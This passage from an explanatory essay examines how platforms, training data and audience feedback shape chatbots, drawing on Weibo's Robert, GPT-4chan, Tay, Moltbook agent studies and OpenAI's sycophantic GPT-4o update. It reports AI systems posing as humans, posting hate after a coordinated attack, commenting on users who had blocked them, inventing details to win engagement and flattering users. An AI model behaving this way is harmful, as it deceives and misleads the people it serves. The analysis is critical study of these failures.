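毛巾 (2026), in *当AI学会抬杠，人类做喷子都需要门槛了*, attributes Robert's memes and veiled sarcasm to its training on Weibo text. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on Robert's resemblance to Weibo's users, which could have other causes. Weibo also designed Robert to liven up the comments, and Robert replies to people who write in that style. Measuring how much that training contributed would require a copy trained without Weibo text.

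Robert comments on strangers' posts because Weibo set it up to do so. If ordinary users often get no comments, as Xu said, a bot that followed Weibo users' habits would usually stay silent. After complaints, Weibo said the bot would interact only with people who followed its account, though users reported that it could still comment on their posts after they had blocked it. In March 2024, an update let it hold a conversation instead of leaving a single comment.

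Robert was still active in late 2026. Its following grew from 716,000 in March 2024 to 2.02 million by September 2026, and Weibo added a second account, whose name roughly means "Robert the onlooker". On October 30, the comedian Pang Bo announced that he had found the well-hidden setting that stopped the second account from interacting with him, and jokingly declared his comment section a refuge for human civilization. Two minutes later, the official account of Alibaba's chatbot Qwen congratulated him on the peace and quiet and called the comment section "our" refuge.

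钛媒体 contrasts Qwen's social skill with Robert's tactlessness. If that difference is typical, Weibo's audience can't fully explain Robert's manner, because both bots answer the same kind of people on the same platform. But as with Grok and Perplexity's bot, the comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the developers' aims. It also relies on a single exchange and a journalist's impression.

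In July 2026, Weibo began a small test of another tool, which simulates the comments a post might attract before the user publishes it. Users can choose a normal or a contrarian mode, and 毛巾 reports that most of the bloggers in the test chose the contrarian one. Some users suspect that the tool was developed from Robert. Either way, a developer can evidently use one platform's comments to produce more than one tone, and someone still has to choose which to use.

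### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, built GPT-4chan to sound like a typical user of /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where conspiracy theories, racism and sexism are common. He took a publicly available language model and trained it further on posts from the board. *Automated Trolling*, a University of Pittsburgh case study, identifies the source of the posts as *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, a public collection covering three and a half years of the board. According to GPT-3 Demo's *GPT-4chan*, the starting model was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it went through the posts once during training.

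Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ itself. He called it "good, in a terrible sense" and said it captured the board's mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust. Fortune (2022) reported that many readers took it for a person.

The first bot ran for 48 hours. Users noticed it and argued over who was behind the posts. Some suspected a bot, and others blamed undercover government officials. Most didn't realize that nine more bots were running on the second day. Together the bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which The Next Web puts at more than 10% of the board's posts that day. Kilcher upgraded the bots and ran them for another day, bringing the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

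The rate of posting helped give the first bot away, according to The Gradient. Fifteen thousand posts a day is roughly one a minute from each bot, around the clock. The other big clue was its many replies with no text. People on /pol/ also leave the text blank, but they usually attach an image, which GPT-4chan couldn't do. It had presumably learned the habit from image-only posts, which appeared blank in its training text. If so, users caught the bot because it accurately copied a record of the board that left out the images.

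Neither clue had much to do with how the bot wrote. This fits the earlier evidence that readers often mistake generated Reddit conversations for real ones.

Of the four bots, GPT-4chan provides the best evidence that training data can set a chatbot's manner. Kilcher added no assistant training that might have made it polite. But he trained the bot on /pol/ and then had it answer /pol/ threads, so he didn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the setting. Any model that continues text will tend to match the tone of a hateful thread. To measure what the 134.5 million posts added, Kilcher would have had to run the original GPT-J in the same threads. Asking GPT-4chan for help with a cover letter would have shown whether its hateful tone extended beyond /pol/.

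### Tay and XiaoIce

Microsoft's two chatbots are a popular example of the influence of platform culture because the same company built both and they turned out so differently. XiaoIce came out in China in 2014. Microsoft's engineers trained it on real human chatter, which made it very good at banter, according to *To Make AI More Human, Teach It to Chitchat* (2016), a Wired article reposted on the site Futurist Gerd. In the article's example, XiaoIce calls the film star Tang Wei a goddess who "stole my heart" and then married someone else. People also confided in it about breakups and lost jobs, and often told it they loved it, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

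By 2016, 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and its success encouraged Microsoft to try something similar on Twitter. In March of that year, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Within hours it was repeating racist and political messages, and then it began producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. In less than a day, it was praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline and apologized.

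Motherboard partly blamed Twitter, saying that it was often "a hub for abusive language" and that XiaoIce had never faced such abuse. According to an article on a Harvard website, other observers speculated that strong free speech protections in the United States had made the difference.

Microsoft's explanation was narrower. Peter Lee, the head of its research division, said that a small group of people had coordinated an attack on a weakness in Tay. The company had stress-tested Tay, studied how users reacted to it and installed filters, but it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Fortune (2016) pointed out that Lee didn't say what the oversight was. One known weakness was that Tay would repeat things on request, which accounts for some of its worst tweets but can't account for the offensive ones it composed itself.

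The competing explanations are easier to compare if we split the risk into two parts:

chance of failure = chance of an attack × chance that the attack succeeds

Platform culture mainly affects whether users try to corrupt a chatbot, while the bot's design and filters mostly determine whether they succeed. Twitter had plenty of people who might enjoy corrupting a corporate chatbot, and Tay's replies were public, so anyone could see that the attack was working and join in. Someone telling XiaoIce about a breakup had much less reason to provoke it.

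If XiaoIce never faced an attack like the one on Tay, we can't conclude from its good record that its design was safer, because a version with the same weakness as Tay would have had the same peaceful two years. The record also doesn't show that Chinese platforms gave XiaoIce a kinder character, since Microsoft had trained it for friendly conversation and people seem to have used it for that.

Tay's failure is also poor evidence that it absorbed Twitter's culture. Tay took its language, including Holocaust denial, from a small group that set out to corrupt it, not from most Twitter users. The best-supported explanation is that a weakness in the design let coordinated provocation succeed, while Twitter's culture made the provocation more likely. It is impossible to tell from one attack how much more likely. Microsoft could have learned more by putting Tay on a quieter platform and running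 the same attack on XiaoIce.

### Why the older bots are a poor guide to current ones

GPT-4chan is the closest of the three to current technology, since it learned by predicting the next word, as today's models do in pretraining. But Kilcher stopped there, while a company today would normally add post-training and a system prompt. Those steps can matter more than the posts, as they did in the experiment that mixed 4chan text into pretraining. GPT-4chan therefore shows roughly how much a board's posts can change a model without those later steps.

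Tay has even less in common with a current chatbot. If someone abuses a chatbot today, the abuse normally affects only that conversation. The abuse can reach other people's conversations if the chatbot stores it in shared memory, retrieves it in a search, or replies in a public thread where the abuse is still visible. Grok's failure in July 2025 looked a lot like Tay's, but xAI traced it to Grok's instructions.

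Current models can also do much more than repeat a sentence or chat about film stars. The XiaoIce of 2016 could answer only simple questions, and Wired compared it to a stripped-down version of Cortana, then Microsoft's voice assistant. People bring political disputes and requests for harmful advice to current chatbots, and the friendliness of a bot that mostly made small talk is weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle them.

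## What audience reaction does to a model on a platform

People can respond to a chatbot's posts with likes, replies, complaints or silence. The effect on the chatbot depends on whether anyone retrains it. If its weights stay fixed, a reaction can affect later posts only by appearing in the text the model reads. If the developer trains the model on the reactions, they can affect any conversation, including those with people who never saw the original posts.

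### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is the largest example of the first situation. It copies Reddit's layout, but its accounts belong to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own. Agents post in topical forums, comment and vote, while people are supposed to only watch. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) analyzed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

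An agent joins when its owner installs Moltbook's instructions in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, looking at the feed and possibly commenting or posting (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026). The owner can also give it a personality in its system prompt. This routine does not retrain the underlying model.

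The agents on Moltbook don't react much to each other. Of the 6.7 million comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, 97.3% had no upvotes and only 1,084 had a downvote. Of the agents that posted, 91.4% never returned to their own threads. The researchers also used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to see how behavior changed when the files did. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed behavior immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist, so upvoting depended partly on the operator's instructions.

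### Forums that grew apart

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, looked at whether Moltbook's forums still developed their own ways of writing. They analyzed 377,018 posts from 42 active forums, leaving out the catch-all general one.

The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the vocabularies of paired forums rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Divergence rose in 816 of the 861 pairs, though the trend was statistically clear in only 443.

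To compare individual posts, they used a model that turns each post into a list of 384 numbers, giving similar lists to posts with similar content. For two lists a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Posts became clearly more alike in 12 forums and clearly less alike in eight. Random samples from all 42 forums became slightly less alike.

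Some of the growth in divergence may be an artifact of smaller samples, which produce higher divergence. The method doesn't hold the amount of text constant from week to week, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report that daily posting fell by half after March 1. The timeline is also inconsistent, since the data cover 100 days, or about 14 weeks, but the results cover 18 weeks.

Li, Han and colleagues then checked whether the agents had changed by looking at those active in at least 10 of the weeks. In most forums, these agents' posts did not become more alike, and they did not clearly converge in any of the forums that had converged overall.

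Newcomers fit the forum they chose from the start. Their first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to that forum's average post, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other forum. Agents whose posts were closer to their forum's average also stayed longer (3.69 weeks compared with 3.40) and posted more often. The researchers conclude that the forums grew distinct mainly through selection, and that individual agents adapted little.

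Votes could have reinforced this, because posts closer to the forum's average scored higher. After adjustments for post length, forum, week and other factors, the relationship was:

change in log(1 + score) = 0.28 × change in similarity

For the gap between 0.34 and 0.47, this gives 0.28 × 0.13 ≈ 0.036, so one plus the score would be about 4% higher. The relationship disappeared when the researchers shuffled the votes, so it probably isn't due to chance. But 4% is a weak reward on a site where the median post scored 0, and the agents' lengths of stay differed by only about two days.

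### Whether agents follow the votes

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested directly for a response to approval, using 290,251 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest. Then they checked whether the agent's next ten posts had moved toward the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones:

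net progress = change in distance from unpopular posts − change in distance from popular posts

A positive result would mean that the agent's writing had become more like its own successful posts. The results centered on zero, and shuffling the votes barely changed them. Commenting on another agent's post had no visible effect either. An agent's next 20 posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

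The researchers also published 45 posts on Moltbook asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received any valid recommendations. The researchers thus found no evidence here that the agents shared an idea of who mattered on the platform.

The voting test is less informative if most posts score close to zero. An agent's three "most popular" posts may then barely outscore its others, leaving little signal even for an agent that follows votes closely.

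*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, and that their later posts matched their public self-descriptions less closely. To measure the first effect, the researchers calculated what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one, and treated a share above half as a sign that the agent had responded to the reward. But early posts may have earned more votes because they had less competition. An agent's most upvoted post would then tend to come early, and most of its posts would come later, even if the agent never saw the votes.

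The drift away from self-descriptions is also doubtful. The average similarity between an agent's posts and its self-description fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. But when Feng and colleagues paired descriptions with posts by random other agents, the median similarity was 0.491, so the descriptions revealed little about an agent's posts even on the first day. Some of the decline may also have come from agents introducing themselves first and then moving on to other subjects.

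*MoltNet* has better evidence that agents react to what is in their context. When automated posts for creating a crypto token flooded the site, 305 of the 886 posts discussing them were complaints, some about the lack of real conversation. Because the spam was in their context, the agents could complain about it without having changed in any lasting way.

### Selection or instant adaptation

The case for selection depends on measures that mix style with topic. Newcomers matched their forum most closely in the one named after USDC, a digital currency, where the gap in similarity was 0.40. Posts about USDC will resemble each other however they are written. The vocabulary comparison also left out common function words, which reflect style more than topic.

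To check for this problem, Li, Han and colleagues divided the posts in each forum into five topics and measured convergence within each topic. Similarity rose in 103 of 170 cases, but only 27 of the 170 trends were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about eight or nine significant trends. Some convergence remains within topics, but much less than the phrase distinct "linguistic identities" suggests.

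A more basic problem is that a language model can imitate a forum it has just read, while people take months to learn a forum's jargon. If an agent reads some of a forum's posts before writing its first, that post may already be adapted to the forum. The agent would look like a good fit on arrival and have no reason to converge further, which is the same pattern the researchers attribute to selection.

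*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that agents don't adapt instantly to the forum they post in. The study compared five Moltbook forums with Reddit communities on the same subjects, such as philosophy and trading. A classifier that guessed which of the five forums a Moltbook text came from was right 60.3% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 80.2% when the researchers removed agents that posted in more than one of the forums. These agents apparently kept their usual subjects and manner when they moved between forums. If they had adapted fully to each forum, removing them should have made little difference.

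Owners may also have chosen which forums their agents post in. If an owner uses the system prompt to tell an agent to discuss digital currencies in the USDC forum, the agent posts there because of that instruction, not because of how other agents write there. Li, Han and colleagues couldn't see the prompts, so they used agents' public self-descriptions, which explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers fit. The prompts could still explain more of it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a forum that matched their description, which suggests that the descriptions reveal little about what agents were set up to do.

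Whether agents adapt to their audience also depends on their memory. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* and *Form Without Function* both describe agents without lasting memory of earlier sessions, but Li, Li and Zhou list memory as one of Moltbook's features. Memory may vary with how owners configure their agents. An agent that can't remember last week's votes can't learn from them, so a lack of gradual adaptation on Moltbook is weak evidence about a chatbot that keeps notes on its audience.

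Finally, people were steering some of the agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but according to Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them. Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who tells it to post at other times will make them less even. By this measure, of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

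Evidence from a 44-hour shutdown supports this method. Owners had to log their agents in again afterward, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But timing can only suggest who triggered a post. An agent can post at regular intervals under a prompt that dictates its opinions, and *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some posts may come from people imitating agents.

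### Reddit's layout without Reddit's manner

Many language models have read a lot of Reddit, and Moltbook gives them a site that looks like it. That could have been enough to bring out a Reddit-like voice. Goyal and colleagues found large differences instead, in 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit:

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| "I" and related words, share of words in posts | 1.8% | 6.6% |
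| Negative emotion words, share of words in posts | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Swear words, share of words in comments | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Authors active in more than one of the five forums | 33.8% | 0.5% |
| Classifier accuracy at picking the author out of 50 | 89.6% | 45.8% |

The gap in meaning was widest in r/offmychest, a Reddit forum for personal confessions. The agents came closest to people in discussions of trading and consciousness, where an impersonal tone fits better.

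Individual agents were also much easier to recognize than individual people, even when the classifier had the same number of texts from each author. If the audience were making the agents' writing less distinctive, one would expect them to be harder to recognize. However, the comparison covers only two weeks, and the agents' audience consisted mostly of other agents. It shows that Reddit's layout didn't make the agents sound like Reddit's users, but replies from real Reddit users might have had more effect.

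### Training on what an audience picks

In the second situation, the audience's choices become training data. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, built a small version with two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. One of their tasks was to write social media posts about news articles, and the procedure went as follows:

1. The model read an article and wrote two competing posts, each after some written reasoning.
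2. Twenty simulated users read both posts, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. GPT-4o mini played all of them, using a different short biography for each.
3. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the post that most users chose, along with the reasoning behind it. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the users' thoughts.

They trained on 1,024 articles and tested on another 1,024. GPT-4o then judged whether the new posts contained disinformation.

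The paper's summary reports a 7.5% boost in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, both from Qwen with text feedback. The engagement figure means that simulated users preferred the trained model's post to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model gave the death toll as 80.

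The other runs look quite different. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated users described only by demographics, such as age and income:

| Model and training | Wins, users with biographies | Change in disinformation | Wins, users with demographics | Change in disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chosen posts | 55.4% | +139.2% | 52.4% | −11.9% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | +188.6% | 55.7% | +77.4% |
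| Llama, chosen posts | 52.8% | −14.7% | 55.1% | −25.1% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | −28.9% | 55.8% | −3.4% |

Every trained model became more popular, but disinformation increased in only three of the eight runs, so training on an audience's choices doesn't always make a model less truthful. In a separate task, where the models wrote campaign statements for politicians, populist rhetoric increased in all eight runs, by 6% to 25%.

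Users' choices between two posts can't fully explain the largest increase. If 1.66% of the training drafts contained disinformation and users had always preferred those drafts, about 3.3% of the winning posts would have contained it, but Qwen reached 4.79%. It may have learned a broader habit from the winners, such as adding vivid details, and made some of them up. Fine-tuning could also have made it less accurate regardless of which posts users chose. Training another copy on randomly chosen posts would help separate these explanations, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals and with each other.

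The percentages are also fragile because GPT-4o may have missed some disinformation. Human annotators checked ten posts that it had flagged as disinformation and ten that it hadn't, and found disinformation in one of the unflagged posts. If that rate held generally, GPT-4o would have missed more disinformation than it flagged for either original model. Ten posts are far too few to establish the rate, but a small change in how much GPT-4o missed could change the results considerably.

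Even a weak preference could matter if a company repeated the process. Suppose 2% of a model's drafts contain an invented detail, and users choose such a draft over an honest one 60% of the time. If p is the current share, the share among the winners is:

new share = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

One round raises the share from 2% to 2.4%. If the model reproduces the winners' rate each time, ten rounds raise it to about 11%. El and Zou ran one round, so their experiment didn't test whether the increase would compound like this in real training.

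### What simulated users can show

Simulated users are inexpensive and consistent, which makes them useful for testing whether a training method can make a model behave worse. They are less useful for predicting what users on a real platform would reward. El and Zou's simulated users saw the posts but not the article, so they had no good way to notice a wrong death toll. On a real platform, someone may reply with the right number. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication.

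They tested one result from a sales task on people, but ran no such test for social media posts. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated users, which suggests that the simulation is a reasonable guide to how people respond to sales pitches.

The simulated users also had to read both posts and choose one, whereas a developer who trained on likes would learn only from people who chose to react.

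### The ChatGPT update that flattered too much

OpenAI has described a case involving real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more flattering and agreeable. The chatbot also validated users' doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had also changed how it used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI also said that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, which probably made the problem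 worse.

The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without them, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed. But the case shows how users' approval can mislead a developer. Users seemed to like the new model in a trial before the release. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the model.

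ChatGPT's ratings come from the person who asked the question, who has an obvious reason to enjoy being agreed with. Likes on a public reply can come from onlookers, who may prefer to see that person mocked. Training on private ratings could therefore lead a chatbot to flatter users, while training on public likes could lead it to mock them. No experiment here compared the two. Likes may also be too rare to affect training much, since most of Grok's replies on X get none.

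### When a model's posts become training data

A model can also influence its successors without ratings, when a developer trains a new model on platform text that includes the earlier model's posts. If the new model also posts on that platform, the process can repeat.

Whether this strengthens a habit depends on how much of the text comes from the model and whether the audience favors the habit. Suppose people on a platform use a certain kind of joke in 10% of their posts. Let m be the model's share of the training text, and let a be the factor by which selection for popular posts multiplies the joke's frequency in the model's contribution. If each new model reproduces the rate in its training text, then:

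next model's rate = (1 − m) × 10% + m × a × current model's rate

Without selection (a = 1), the model's rate moves toward the people's 10% over time. With a = 1.5, it settles at about 11% if the model writes a fifth of the text, but at 40% if the model writes three-fifths. The loop is therefore a much bigger concern on a platform full of bots than on one where a single chatbot writes a small share of the posts. Later training could change any of these rates.

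Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, measured one step of this loop. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, an existing chatbot, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, and fine-tuned another copy on the same number of Reddit posts. They used light, medium and heavy training, with one, two and three passes through the posts and progressively larger adapters. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and had another model rate how well-behaved their answers to open questions were. Both scores run up to 100:

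| Training | Truthfulness, Moltbook | Truthfulness, Reddit | Behavior, Moltbook | Behavior, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 36.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Light | 23.1 | 20.9 | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Medium | 21.2 | 21.3 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Heavy | 18.7 | 21.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 |

Training on text written by AI agents lowered truthfulness from 36.6 to 18.7. Training on Reddit posts lowered it nearly as much, and slightly more with light training, so the drop doesn't show that agent-written text is especially harmful. The behavior scores were too erratic to separate the two platforms, with margins of error of about 15 points or more after medium training.

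Much of the damage may come from training a finished chatbot on raw posts of any kind, as in the Brain Rot experiment. Brach and colleagues didn't train a copy of the model on ordinary web text, so they can't say whether social media posts are worse than other writing. They also didn't test whether the model had begun to sound like Moltbook posts.

An automatic classifier rated 66.6% of Moltbook's posts as neutral and 19.5% as positive, and another found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 posts. The researchers suspect that this mild tone is left over from the models' safety training. Training later models on such posts might make them dull rather than hostile, though this is a prediction.

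Their experiment covers only one round of collecting posts and training a model on them. They didn't put the retrained model back on Moltbook, collect its posts and train another model on those. They also didn't use votes to choose the training posts, so the experiment can't show whether an audience would strengthen a habit from one version of the model to the next.

A platform's owner could interrupt part of the loop by leaving its chatbot's posts out of the training data, but the data could still include screenshots, quotations and catchphrases that people had copied from the chatbot.
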